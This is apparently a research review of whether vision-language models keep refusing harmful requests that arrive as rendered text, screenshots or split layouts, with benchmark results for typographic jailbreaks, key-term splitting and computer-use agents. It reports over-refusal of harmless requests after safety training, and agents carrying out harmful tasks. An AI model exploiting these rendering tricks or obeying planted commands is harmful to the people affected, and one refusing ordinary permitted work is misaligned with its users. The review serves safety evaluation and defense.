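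Yousaf and colleagues found far worse over-refusal after VLGuard training. The paper's text gives LLaVA-CoT's average over-refusal rate as 97.4%, but its results table lists 99.8% and 86.7% on two benchmarks, which average about 93%. Yet the model correctly answered 64.8% of questions about text in photographs, up from 62.8% before training, so it had not learned to refuse every image that contained words. Perhaps the safety data includes examples that resemble a harmless request with an alarming word in it, but none that resemble a short factual question about a shop sign.

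### Harmless requests as images

The obvious check is to give VLGuard-trained models harmless requests in FigStep's style, but searches found no such test. Yousaf and colleagues ran this kind of test on models with other kinds of safety training, using XSTest's harmless questions written on blank white images.

| LLaVA-CoT | FigStep attack success rate | Refusals of harmless rendered questions |
|---|---|---|
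| No added safety training | 81.2% | 25.2% |
| Think-in-Safety | 5.2% | 52.8% |
| SGSA | 2.0% | 34.6% |

Think-in-Safety trains the model on reasoning and responses written by a stronger model. Yousaf and colleagues' method, SGSA, uses the same requests but has the model write its own safe reasoning and refusals with guidance. After SGSA, LLaVA-CoT gave harmful answers to very few FigStep questions, while its refusal rate on harmless rendered questions rose by only about 9 percentage points. A second model, R1-OneVision, showed a similar pattern. Both sets of questions were rendered as text, so these models must have been responding at least partly to the words in the images. But the sets also differed in layout and typed prompt, which could explain part of the contrast.

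This is some of the best evidence that training can teach a model to refuse rendered requests without making it refuse text images in general. It does not settle what VLGuard taught, because two models with similar attack success rates can have learned quite different things. Think-in-Safety, for example, nearly matched VLGuard on FigStep but doubled refusals of harmless questions.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) has a much larger set of suitable images. It pairs 1,200 harmful instructions with harmless versions and renders all of them as images. Each image also appears in five altered versions, for a total of 14,400 test cases. The typed prompt that comes with each image is neutral, so any over-refusal comes from the image. The evaluation covered 18 VLMs. Running the benchmark on a model before and after VLGuard training would show whether the training taught the model to refuse harmful words or to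 refuse pages of text.

### Applying typed refusals to images

More recently, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could be made to apply its existing refusals of typed requests to image requests. They changed the model's internal activity, much as D'Incà and colleagues did for harmful pictures. The direction of this change was the average difference in activity between harmful typed requests that the model refused and risky image requests that it failed to refuse. They refined the direction to limit its effect on harmless inputs, then added it at one layer.

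| FigStep attack success rate | Original model | With the added direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 43.0% | 19.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.8% | 1.4% |

The refinement explains little of this improvement, since the unrefined direction already lowered the rate to 12.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and to 0% for Gemma-3-12B. These models could evidently refuse most rendered requests once something activated the refusal, which fits the view that typed and rendered requests share a mechanism. However, Xiao and colleagues used 300 samples from an image-and-text safety benchmark to find and refine the direction, so the result doesn't show transfer from text alone.

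It is also unclear how selective the added direction is on text images, because none of the tests paired harmful rendered requests with harmless ones in the same style. One of the three tests of general ability, MM-Vet, used the same 217 questions that the researchers had used as harmless examples during refinement, so the lack of decline there means little. The other two showed only small changes in Qwen3-VL-8B. On a benchmark that gives credit only for responses that are both safe and helpful, the model's score rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, which would not happen if it refused indiscriminately.

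A simpler approach is to tell the model to refuse. Yousaf and colleagues added a short instruction saying that the input was harmful and the model should decline. This cut LLaVA-CoT's harmful answers from 55.6% to 0% on typed requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% on rendered ones. Part of that difference may again come from the lack of an image in the typed test, but two other models given a similar warning also gave harmful answers more often to rendered requests than to typed ones. The rates were 39.2% against 25.3% for R1-OneVision and 21.0% against 2.0% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

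The models may not have connected the warning with the words in the image. A failure to recognise harm doesn't easily explain these results, because the warning already identified the input as harmful. Yousaf and colleagues tried five other instructions, including one to treat text in an image exactly as if the user had typed it. With the best of the five, attacks still succeeded 25.2% of the time against LLaVA-CoT and 22.9% of the time against R1-OneVision.

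Fine-tuning worked better than instructions, but the results depended heavily on the target responses. SGSA, which guides the model's reasoning and its final response in separate steps, lowered LLaVA-CoT's FigStep rate to 2.0%. Training on responses produced with the same guidance in a single step left the rate at 61.5%. Both cases used the same training requests, so whether a refusal carries over to rendered text depends on how the training responses are written as well as on the form of the requests. SGSA was less effective on BeaverTails-V, another image safety benchmark, where LLaVA-CoT still gave harmful responses to 30.0% of the requests, down from 61.8%.

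### New topics and new forms

In most of these studies, the training and test requests differ in topic, wording, image type and lettering at once. Zong and colleagues isolated topic in one experiment by removing the privacy examples from a 500-image version of VLGuard. The model trained on the remaining images still gave no harmful answers on the privacy-related test images. Refusal carried over to a new topic, although a model that readily refused any image would have produced the same result.

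Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested both a new topic and a new form, and checked for over-refusal. They varied the form of the answer rather than the form of the request. Some VLMs can answer a question about an image with the coordinates of a point or box, which a robot or another program can then act on. The researchers asked the same harmful questions about the same images, once for a written answer and once for a location. Across five models, refusal rates were on average 31 to 59 percentage points lower for location requests, depending on the topic.

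They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals from two topics, direct harm and social bias, and compared training mixtures to see which kinds of refusal carried over to a third topic, physical dangers involving robots.

| Refusals on the held-out topic | Written answer requested | Location requested |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| Trained on both forms | 79.9% | 68.9% |
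| Safety examples for written answers only | 63.4% | 3.0% |
| Safety examples for locations only | 84.8% | 71.3% |

Refusals carried over to the new topic fairly well. They did not carry over from written answers to locations, even though the images and questions were the same. The comparison between those two rows is uneven, because the mixture with written answers contained only 20 refusals and the mixture with locations contained 100. But those 20 were enough to raise refusals of requests for written answers by almost 18 points.

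On the two topics that the training did cover, refusals of requests for locations fell below their original level, from 9.7% to 1.8% and from 15.0% to 0%. A lack of transfer alone would have left them unchanged. The training mixture still included 1,548 ordinary requests for locations, all of which the model learned to answer, so a request for coordinates had become a cue to comply. The same kind of cue may have undermined the text-only training in Zong and colleagues' study. This result suggests that adding harmless rendered text to a training set that contains no harmful rendered text could make a model less likely to refuse rendered requests.

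Training on locations alone protected both forms, but it raised over-refusal from 15.3% to 55.0% on a separate benchmark of harmless requests for written answers, compared with 24.7% when the training covered both forms. The harmless examples seem to have limited over-refusal mainly in their own form. If fonts and layouts behave the same way, developers would need harmful and harmless examples in each broad form of text. However, asking for coordinates changes the model's task much more than a new font does, so fonts may well need less separate coverage.

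### The missing test

None of these experiments trained a model on some text styles and tested it on a style left out of training, and searches of the research literature found no such test for refusals. Whether training on one typeface protects against another therefore remains unmeasured.

Chakraborty and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained LLaVA on FigStep alone and tested it on other image attacks. With Llama Guard judging the responses, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only from 75.7% to 61.1% on Jailbreak in Pieces. The rate rose slightly, from 37.5% to 38.2%, on a small version of JailBreakV, which collects attacks from eight sources. Volunteers who judged a small sample of responses found a much larger drop on Jailbreak in Pieces, from 92.0% to 32.7%. Unlearning on FigStep worked better than fine-tuning by Llama Guard's judgments, lowering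 the rate to 28.5% on Jailbreak in Pieces and 21.0% on JailBreakV.

Fine-tuning on a more varied set, drawn from JailBreakV but without the test examples, worked far better than fine-tuning on FigStep. It cut Llama Guard's rates to 7.9% on Jailbreak in Pieces and 6.8% on JailBreakV. The Jailbreak in Pieces result is more informative, because the JailBreakV test used the same kinds of attack as the training data. Variety therefore appears to help refusals carry over to new image attacks, but the attacks differed in much more than their lettering. The model fine-tuned on FigStep had not fully learned to refuse even the FigStep images, so its failures elsewhere are weak evidence of how a well-learned refusal would fare in a new font.

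## What font, size, rotation and blur change

Without a test that trains refusals on some text styles and measures them on others, the best evidence comes from experiments that change only the look of the text shown to a finished model. These experiments bear on whether a new style changes the model's decision to refuse or only its ability to read.

### Twelve font sizes

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of this kind. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a part of SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, that uses known attack methods to get past refusals. They rendered each prompt in black sans-serif type on a white 1,024-by-1,024-pixel square, at twelve sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, with a neutral typed instruction to follow the image. Four models received the images and, separately, the same prompts as typed text. For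 the three proprietary models, the researchers turned off the hosting service's guardrails. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained anything useful for the harmful purpose.

| Attack success rate | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
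| 12 to 28 pixels (range over nine sizes) | 5.7–7.7% | 16.4–18.8% | 72.6–75.5% | 41.4–48.2% |
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Very small type produced the fewest harmful answers in every model. The rate rose steeply as type size increased to about 10 pixels, then levelled off, with the highest values between 10 and 20 pixels. One would expect such a threshold from the way images become tokens. In Qwen3-VL, one visual token covers roughly 40 letters of 6-pixel type but only about four of 20-pixel type.

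The peaks in the middle of the range are probably not important. When Balakrishnan and colleagues measured unaltered 20-pixel text again as the baseline for another test, Qwen3-VL-4B's rate was 43.4% instead of 48.2%. That gap is larger than most of the differences between readable sizes. Claude's higher rate at 10 pixels may be real, but it is only about 3 points above its rate at 12.

Above 10 pixels, tripling the letter size barely changed the rate of harmful answers. This fits the idea that refusal depends on what the text means, and that style matters only when it affects legibility. It doesn't prove it, because the study reports harmful answers but not refusal rates or transcripts. A model might read slightly more at larger sizes but also refuse slightly more, leaving the rate of harmful answers about the same.

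### Why typed prompts did better

Typed prompts succeeded more often than rendered ones against GPT-4o (36% compared with 8% at the best font size) and Claude (47% compared with 22%). The gap was smaller for Mistral and almost absent for Qwen3-VL-4B. But in the FigStep experiments on older open models, images had produced more harmful answers than typed text.

The choice of prompts explains part of the reversal. FigStep started from plain questions, while these prompts came from attacks that people and programs had developed mostly against typed text. One method, GCG, supplied 229 of the 1,000 prompts and adds a string of characters that a program has optimised to weaken refusals. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 76.4% of the GCG prompts when they were typed and 4.9% when they were rendered at 20 pixels, which accounts for nearly 60% of its overall gap between typed and rendered prompts. The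 string's effect depends on its exact tokens, and drawing it as an image replaces those with visual tokens. But Qwen3-VL-4B's rate on the same prompts hardly changed (71.6% typed and 72.9% rendered), perhaps because it would have answered many of them without the string.

The other attack methods also worked less well as images on the two stricter models. On the 582 prompts labelled simply as jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 10.1% to 2.2% for GPT-4o and from 42.8% to 21.0% for Claude. Larger letters did not narrow the gap, so poor legibility is unlikely to be the reason. These models may refuse disguised requests more readily when they arrive as images, or they may treat the image as something to describe instead of an instruction, but the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

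### Rotation, blur and contrast

Balakrishnan and colleagues then altered the 20-pixel images in nine ways. The table's last column gives a distance between the image and the typed prompt, which the next part explains.

| Alteration | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% | 1.110 |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% | 1.078 |
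| Grey background | 8.1% | 17.0% | 76.0% | 44.0% | 1.090 |
| Low contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% | 1.106 |
| Inverted colours | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% | 1.144 |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% | 1.150 |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% | 1.162 |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% | 1.173 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% | 1.227 |
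| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% | 1.244 |

Changes of colour, contrast and background made little difference. Heavy blur cut the rates sharply, most likely because it destroyed the letters.

Rotation is harder to interpret. Turning a page by 30 degrees cut Mistral's rate in half, even though the letters stay as large and nearly as sharp as before and people read them easily. The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but Claude's rate also fell by about half. Only GPT-4o's rate barely changed, and it was already so low that it had little room to fall. Training data probably contains far more horizontal text than tilted text, so reading failures are the most likely cause. But extra refusals could also produce a drop of this size, and having the models transcribe each rotated page would have helped to separate the two causes.

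### What embedding distance measures

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict all these rates. They used two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which turn both images and text into vectors and place an image near the text that matches it. For each prompt, they scaled the two vectors to length one and measured the distance between them:

d = ‖image vector − text vector‖

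With JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, equivalent to a rise in the cosine from about 0.20 to 0.41. The conversion uses d² = 2 − 2cos θ, where d is the distance between two vectors of length one and θ is the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are unrelated (at right angles).

Across the twelve font sizes, a smaller distance went with more harmful answers. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The researchers conclude that the distance reliably predicts whether an attack will succeed.

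The correlations may reflect little more than legibility. An embedding model that can't read tiny letters will place the image far from its text, and a VLM that can't read them won't answer the request. The two measures would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Each correlation is also based on only twelve averages, two of them from hard-to-read 6- and 8-pixel type. Without those two, the published averages give JinaCLIP correlations of about 0.2 for GPT-4o, 0.8 for Claude, −0.1 for Mistral and −0.6 for Qwen3-VL-4B. More than half of the total fall in distance happened between 10 and 28 pixels, but GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral didn't give more harmful answers over that range.

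Other comparisons in the study also count against a general rule. Moderate blur and a 30-degree rotation put the image at almost the same distance from the text, but Mistral gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the blurred prompts and 37.7% of the rotated ones. Images of GCG prompts were closer to their text than images of prompts from another attack method, TAP, yet GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 4.9% of the GCG images and 38.4% of the TAP images.

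Legibility alone can't explain these effects, however. In their follow-up study, Balakrishnan and Mendapara found that changes to an image could raise the rate of harmful answers by making the text readable or by weakening refusal. Song, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* that models can transcribe degraded text quite accurately and still give more harmful answers to it than to clear text. If so, P(refuse | read) depends on the rendering, which contradicts the strict version of the view that refusal follows meaning.

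### Closer embeddings and safer models

These correlations seem to conflict with ReGap, in which Yang and colleagues found that models whose image tokens lay closer to their text tokens gave fewer harmful answers. But ReGap compared different models, using ordinary photographs and typed requests, while Balakrishnan and colleagues compared different renderings shown to the same model. ReGap also measured distance inside the model under test, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues used separate embedding models.

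Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose model A refuses 90% of the harmful requests it reads, model B refuses 50%, and each answers the rest. If both can read a tenth of the requests in tiny type and all of them in large type, A's attack success rate rises from 1% in tiny type to 10% in large type, and B's rises from 5% to 50%. Within each model, the rendering closer to the text produces more harmful answers because the model can read more of the requests. A is safer than B at either size, perhaps because its image tokens are similar enough to text to trigger refusals learned from text.

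The two findings could still lead to opposite predictions for readable renderings. If closeness to text helps a model apply its refusals, harmful answers should fall slightly as readable renderings get closer to text. Claude's positive correlation above 8 pixels fits this prediction, but much of that correlation comes from the result at 10 pixels.

### Refusal rates on altered images

Ren, Nakov and Naseem report refusals directly in *DUAL-Bench*. They asked 18 models to describe images of harmful instructions, first unaltered and then with five changes: smaller type, mild rotation, a noisy background, a photographic background and a Chinese translation. They had also tried other changes, such as mirrored text, and kept the ones that least disrupted descriptions of harmless instructions.

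Most changes raised refusal rates, typically by 5 to 12 percentage points. With a noisy background, GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose from 70% to 82%, far more than sampling error would explain with 1,200 images. Refusal rates for the Gemini and GPT-5 models changed by less than 5 points on average, while those for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini varied by more than 25 points across the five versions. The translation changes the language as well as the look, so not all of that variation comes from rendering.

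Reading failures don't easily explain a rise in refusals, because a model that could make out only a noisy block of text would have less reason to decline to describe it. The added noise therefore seems to have made GPT-4.1 more cautious. The task was harmless, so the extra refusals were mostly over-refusal, and the result doesn't show how noise affects refusals when the model is asked to carry out a request.

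The paper suggests that GPT-4.1 was shown noisy images during safety training and learned to treat noise as a warning sign. That would be the kind of surface cue the second view predicts, but the explanation is a guess, since the training data is private. Checking whether the model also refuses harmless instructions on the same noisy background would help test it. Some text was also harder to read despite the selection. In a preliminary test, small type cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of direct answers from 92% to 72% on harmless images and from 70% to 34% on harmful ones.

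A scoring method from *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) would suit these experiments better than a single rate. It scores separately whether the response showed awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withheld the requested help.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Missed the hazard | Blind refusal | Deflection |

Small type would be affecting reading if it turned genuine refusals into deflections, and the decision to refuse if it turned them into informed compliance. A weakness of the method is that it measures recognition of the hazard from the response alone, so a model that read the request correctly but gave a curt stock refusal would count as having missed the hazard.

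### Naming a font and being affected by it

Refusals can depend on a font only if information about the font reaches the language model, and models are poor at reporting that information. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 VLMs on 250 images of text in 26 fonts, using four-option questions about font family, size, colour and style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic). Thirteen models named the colour correctly at least 89% of the time. The other two scored about 25% on everything, which is no better than guessing, so they may have had trouble with the question format.

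Accuracy at identifying font families ranged from 25% to 81%. Gemini 3 Flash was well ahead of the rest, and most models scored below 50%. No model exceeded 34% on font style. In another benchmark, the Qwen models' accuracy fell to chance when the text spelled out the name of a different font. They seem to have answered with the name written in the text.

A font can alter a model's answer to an unrelated question through features of its visual tokens, even if the model can't name the font. To name it, the model has to connect those features with a word such as "Helvetica", and few training captions include such words. Similarly, many people who couldn't name a typeface still read some typefaces more slowly than others.

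Zhou, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,000 synthetic examples by training a small set of added weights. Its accuracy at identifying font family rose from 36.8% to 52.8%, and size from 39.2% to 60.0%, but style only from 28.8% to 30.4%. With so little training, the model more likely learned to report features that its encoder already registered than to detect new ones. If so, a refusal could depend on the font, but the experiment doesn't show that any refusal does.

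### How much the look of text matters in ordinary tasks

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, showed that the look of text can change a model's performance. They rendered long documents as images, asked Qwen3-VL-8B typed questions about them, and altered the rendering in three steps while keeping the wording identical. The overall score fell from 39.59 to 37.76, 34.87 and then 29.90, a relative drop of 24.5%. The score for finding a specific fact in the document fell most, from 83.71 to 60.05.

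The strongest alteration changed colour, spacing and size as well as font, so its effect was not due to font alone. Size changed by up to 5 pixels from the standard 12, so some text may have shrunk to 7, close to the range in which the SALAD-Bench prompts became hard to read. *VTCBench* describes a test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that changed one feature at a time. Font size mattered most, while font family and colour had minor effects as long as the contrast was sufficient. Size may therefore have caused much of the drop that Liang and colleagues found.

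Liang and colleagues trained the model to respond to each rendered document as it already responded to the typed version, using no outside answers. After this training, which adjusted both the encoder and the language model, the strongest alteration lowered the score by less than 3 points. The altered pages must therefore have kept most of the text in a form the trained model could recover. These experiments covered only ordinary tasks, but the same method could be used on refusals by training a model to respond to rendered harmful requests as it does to typed ones, then testing it on new fonts.

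Rendering text as an image often affects accuracy more than the choice among standard fonts does. In preliminary tests for *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of general-knowledge questions correctly when they were typed and 68.5% when they were rendered in Arial. Results for Times New Roman and Cambria were similar to Arial's, but a brush-script font lowered accuracy to 64.5%.

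Sun and colleagues found larger effects in some combinations of model and test, where changing the font or colour shifted accuracy by up to 38 points. Of their 60 comparisons with the default rendering, 38 showed a statistically significant difference. Some of these differences were gains, and handwriting was the only style that lowered accuracy on average.

The researchers attribute the wider gap between typed and rendered questions to the model skipping its working when the question is an image. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters when the question was typed and 32 when it was an image, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.7%. They then trained it on its own worked solutions to the typed problems, paired with images of the same problems. Accuracy on images rose to 92.7% even though they had left the vision encoder unchanged, so the encoder had evidently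 been passing on enough to read the problems. A model that reasons about safety before responding might also skip that step when a request arrives as an image, which would weaken refusal even if the model could read the request.

### Handwriting

These results are weaker evidence about real handwriting than they seem, because the "handwriting" in them is a font. Every copy of a letter has the same shape, the lines are straight and the background is clean. A photographed note adds irregular letters, shadows, creases and camera blur, any of which could affect how well a model reads the note or whether it refuses. A limited search found no refusal tests on photographs of real handwriting, though some may exist. Such a test would need a transcript of each note to rule out reading failures.

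## Requests split across a layout or shown in a screenshot

A change of font leaves the whole request in one place, so a model that has read the words has the harmful sentence in front of it. Some layouts break the sentence up, so that neither the typed part nor the words in the image are harmful alone. The model then has to combine the parts before it can recognise any harm. If it answers every request that it combines and does not refuse, the attack success rate becomes:

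ASR = P(read) × P(combine | read) × (1 − P(refuse | combined))

A model that reads every word but can't connect the parts will also look safe, but only because it doesn't understand the request. If a model connects the parts only while writing its response, it may already have begun to comply, since models usually refuse at the start.

Combinations of inputs seem harder for models to judge. *JOINTMMSAFE*, a benchmark of image–text pairs, reports accuracy above 90% when the image or the text alone gives a clear safety signal, and lower accuracy when models must interpret the two together. Filters can also miss harmful content split across several images. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026), four commercial moderation services caught 10% to 30% of image sets that were harmful only in combination.

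### Moving the key terms into an image

*Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that converts typed safety tests into requests split between text and an image. An uncensored language model first shortens any request of more than 200 characters, because many open VLMs read long passages in images poorly. GPT-4o-mini then picks out the terms that make the request harmful. The program draws those terms as a list in an image and leaves the rest of the request typed.

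The researchers tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.6 (7 and 34 billion parameters) and VILA-1.5 (8 and 40 billion). The harmful requests came from two datasets on cyberattacks, one on medical harm and one on hate speech. All four models refused less often when the requests were split. The paper shows the refusal rates only in charts, but the drop was largest for medical requests, which the models often refused when typed. On the hate-speech dataset and one of the cyberattack datasets, the models refused so few typed requests that the rate could not fall much.

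The models' difficulty reading the requests could explain much of this. Downer and colleagues also converted a set of harmless questions, and the models understood nearly all of them when typed but noticeably fewer when split. These questions gave the models nothing to refuse, so safety training can't explain the drop. Some images also had unusual proportions, and the models' own preprocessing stretched or cropped them.

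Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 80 of 100 typed requests and answers 15, but refuses 30 and answers 20 when the same requests are split. If it understood the requests it refused or answered and no others, it understood 95 typed requests but 50 split ones. Had it refused the same share of the requests it understood, it would have refused about 42 of the split ones. Poorer understanding would then account for about 38 of the 50 lost refusals, and a weaker tendency to refuse for about 12.

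Downer and colleagues report that refusals fell even among requests the models understood, so failure to read the text is probably not the whole explanation. But they counted a request as understood if the model either refused it or gave a relevant answer. One of their examples asks for a justification for treating common colds with a cancer drug. A model that missed the words "cancer drug" might defend some milder treatment, and a judge could still find the answer relevant. The drop in refusals could also be larger than reported, because phrases such as "I'm unable" counted as refusals even if the model was only responding to an illegible image.

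Human reviewers checked a random sample of 80 requests, 20 from each harmful dataset, and rated 73 of the summaries good or great. In 75 cases, every term the program extracted was a valid choice, but in 20 of the 80 it left at least one harmful term in the typed text, which would make those requests easier to refuse. Reviewers also judged 87% of the relevance labels good or great and 93% of the refusal labels correct. They did not check whether the VLMs could read the images. The typed versions kept their original wording, so for longer requests the comparison mixes the effects of splitting and shortening.

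### Safe by design or by accident

In *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had people label every response. Each of the 400 prompts combines a short typed phrase with a photograph, such as "Should I drink all of this?" with a picture of bleach. Because the prompts use photographs instead of rendered words, they test whether a model can combine text and image more than whether it can read text in an image. The labels separated responses that were safe by design, because the model recognised the danger, from those that were safe by accident, because the model, for example, misunderstood the prompt, asked for needless clarification or merely described the picture.

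Across the seven open models tested, 28.5% of responses were safe by accident. Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 each gave unsafe responses to 7.3% of prompts, but 53.0% of Qwen2-VL's responses were safe by accident, compared with 9.0% of MiniCPM's. Of the remaining responses, 15.5% of Qwen2-VL's and 8.0% of MiniCPM's were unsafe.

Röttger and colleagues also wrote out the full meaning of each prompt as typed text. This cut MiniCPM's unsafe responses from 7.3% to 2.5% and its accidentally safe ones from 9.0% to 2.3%, so having to combine the parts had made the model less safe and more likely to misunderstand the prompts. GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of prompts in either form. These models are from 2024, and newer ones probably misunderstand fewer prompts.

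A model may score well on such a test without combining the parts, because the benchmark may contain shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues, who found the colour cue in VLGuard, audited five public benchmarks in which a request's safety is supposed to depend on the image. All five had a shortcut that used only one of the two parts. On pairs of requests that shared an image, a classifier that never saw the image reached an AUROC of 0.9645.

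### Dense pages and layered text

*MULTITRUST* included an early test of dense text, using screenshot-style images that showed blocks of writing without windows or menus. Zhang and colleagues combined harmful requests with passages written to talk a model out of refusing. They tested 21 models with the image containing both the request and the persuasive passage, only the passage, or only the request.

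When the image contained both the harmful request and the persuasive passage, InstructBLIP and the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 almost never refused, but they gave no harmful answers either. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of reading and understanding dense text. When they typed the harmful request and left only the persuasive passage in the image, MiniGPT-4 gave far more harmful answers, so caution does not explain why it gave none before. More capable models of the time, including Gemini Pro and the LLaVA family, had higher attack success rates on the dense images.

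Putting only the harmful request in the image greatly reduced refusals in all but three models: GPT-4V, Claude 3 and the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2. That version refused 79.5% of requests in the screenshot-style test overall, but it refused only 1% when the image held a short harmful phrase and the typed prompt asked for the steps. Perhaps it had been reacting more to the persuasive passages, which are conspicuous and resemble known attacks, than to the harmful requests.

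Current models read dense pages far better, but they can still miss text that people can read. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images with thin outlined letters over softly shaded letters that spell something else. At 512 by 512 pixels, ten human readers transcribed the outlined text correctly 99.7% of the time and the shaded text 96.3%. Six recent models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families read the outlined text almost as well as the human readers when told about both layers, but none got more than 1% of the shaded texts right.

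Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels erased the outlines for both people and models, and the models then read 93.7% to 100% of the shaded texts. Their encoders can evidently handle the shaded letters, but the models read the sharper ones instead when both are visible. Because the phrases were harmless, the study measured reading rather than refusal, and it tested only one style and only English.

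This limits what a layout test can measure, because an accurate transcript of one piece of text doesn't show that the model read another piece in the same image. The experimenter has to check each piece separately. Asking for the missing text may not help. When İncidelen and colleagues told the models to expect two texts, the Gemini models usually supplied two, but the second was almost always wrong.

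Ordinary document pages pose a milder version of the problem. Liu and colleagues studied commands that attackers plant in documents and found that models obeyed more of them when the page had larger type or more pixels. Each change raised obedience by more than 25 percentage points in one of the tests. At the lowest resolution, models also scored worse on ordinary questions about the documents (42.21, compared with 48.72 at the default setting), so some of the apparent protection from low resolution came from models reading the page less well.

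### Agents that work from screenshots

Screenshots matter most for computer-use agents, models that operate a computer by looking at its screen, clicking and typing. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the same 52 typed harmful tasks in a terminal, where they received the computer's output as text, and in a graphical interface, where they received it as screenshots.

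| Model | Refused: terminal | Refused: screenshots | Completed harmful task: terminal | Completed harmful task: screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 59.6% | 42.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 11.5% | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.2% | 42.3% | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9% | 0.0% | 90.4% | 88.5% |

Screenshots had no consistent effect on refusal. The average refusal rate across all nine models was 23% in the terminal and 25% with screenshots, but individual models' rates rose or fell substantially. Agents completed far fewer tasks with screenshots, mostly because they got lost in the interface. Claude 4 Sonnet went from completing over half the tasks to none, while its refusal rate barely changed.

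Whether a model acts as an agent may matter more than whether it sees screenshots. Tian and colleagues tested models on another 52 common harmful prompts, first as chatbots and then as terminal agents, without screenshots in either role. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful completions was 4% as a chatbot and 21% as an agent. The agents had instructions to try their best before declaring a task impossible, which may have discouraged refusal.

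Refusal also varies widely between agents. On one set of harmful web tasks in *Fara-7B* (2025), the Fara-7B model refused 81.9% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B refused 5.4%. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), several open phone agents refused nothing, while commercial agents recognised openly malicious tasks but missed many harmful ones that looked ordinary. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested harmless instructions that led to harm in the computer environment. Claude models refused far more of these tasks than open models did, but most systems that added planning software to a model attempted about 95% or more, even when the underlying model had strong safety training. The study counted a task as attempted if the agent went ahead in any of three runs, which makes refusal look rarer than a single run would.

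This evidence doesn't establish whether models refuse harmful requests in realistic screenshots as often as in plain images. Searches found no study that presented the same requests both ways. The refusal rate may depend on whether the user asks the agent to act on the text or the text merely appears on the screen. That distinction greatly affected refusals in the plain-image tests by Li and colleagues.

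### When no single screen is harmful

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on harm that emerges only across several screens. In one of its 600 tasks, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The agent can see on one page that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and on another that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The user has no harmful aim, so the test measures whether an agent notices a danger and stops, which is related to but different from refusing a harmful request.

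The researchers also added a sentence stating the danger. They put it either in the colleague's email, which the agent could read only in a screenshot, or in the user's typed instruction, as a quotation from the colleague. The table gives the share of runs in which each of two versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash carried out the harmful action.

| Where the danger is stated | Original, no reasoning | Original, reasoning | Later build, no reasoning | Later build, reasoning |
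|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (agent must combine screens) | 78.0% | 51.9% | 70.9% | 15.2% |
| In the email on screen | 58.3% | 16.4% | 54.7% | 7.4% |
| In the typed instruction | 14.4% | 1.9% | 26.1% | 0.2% |

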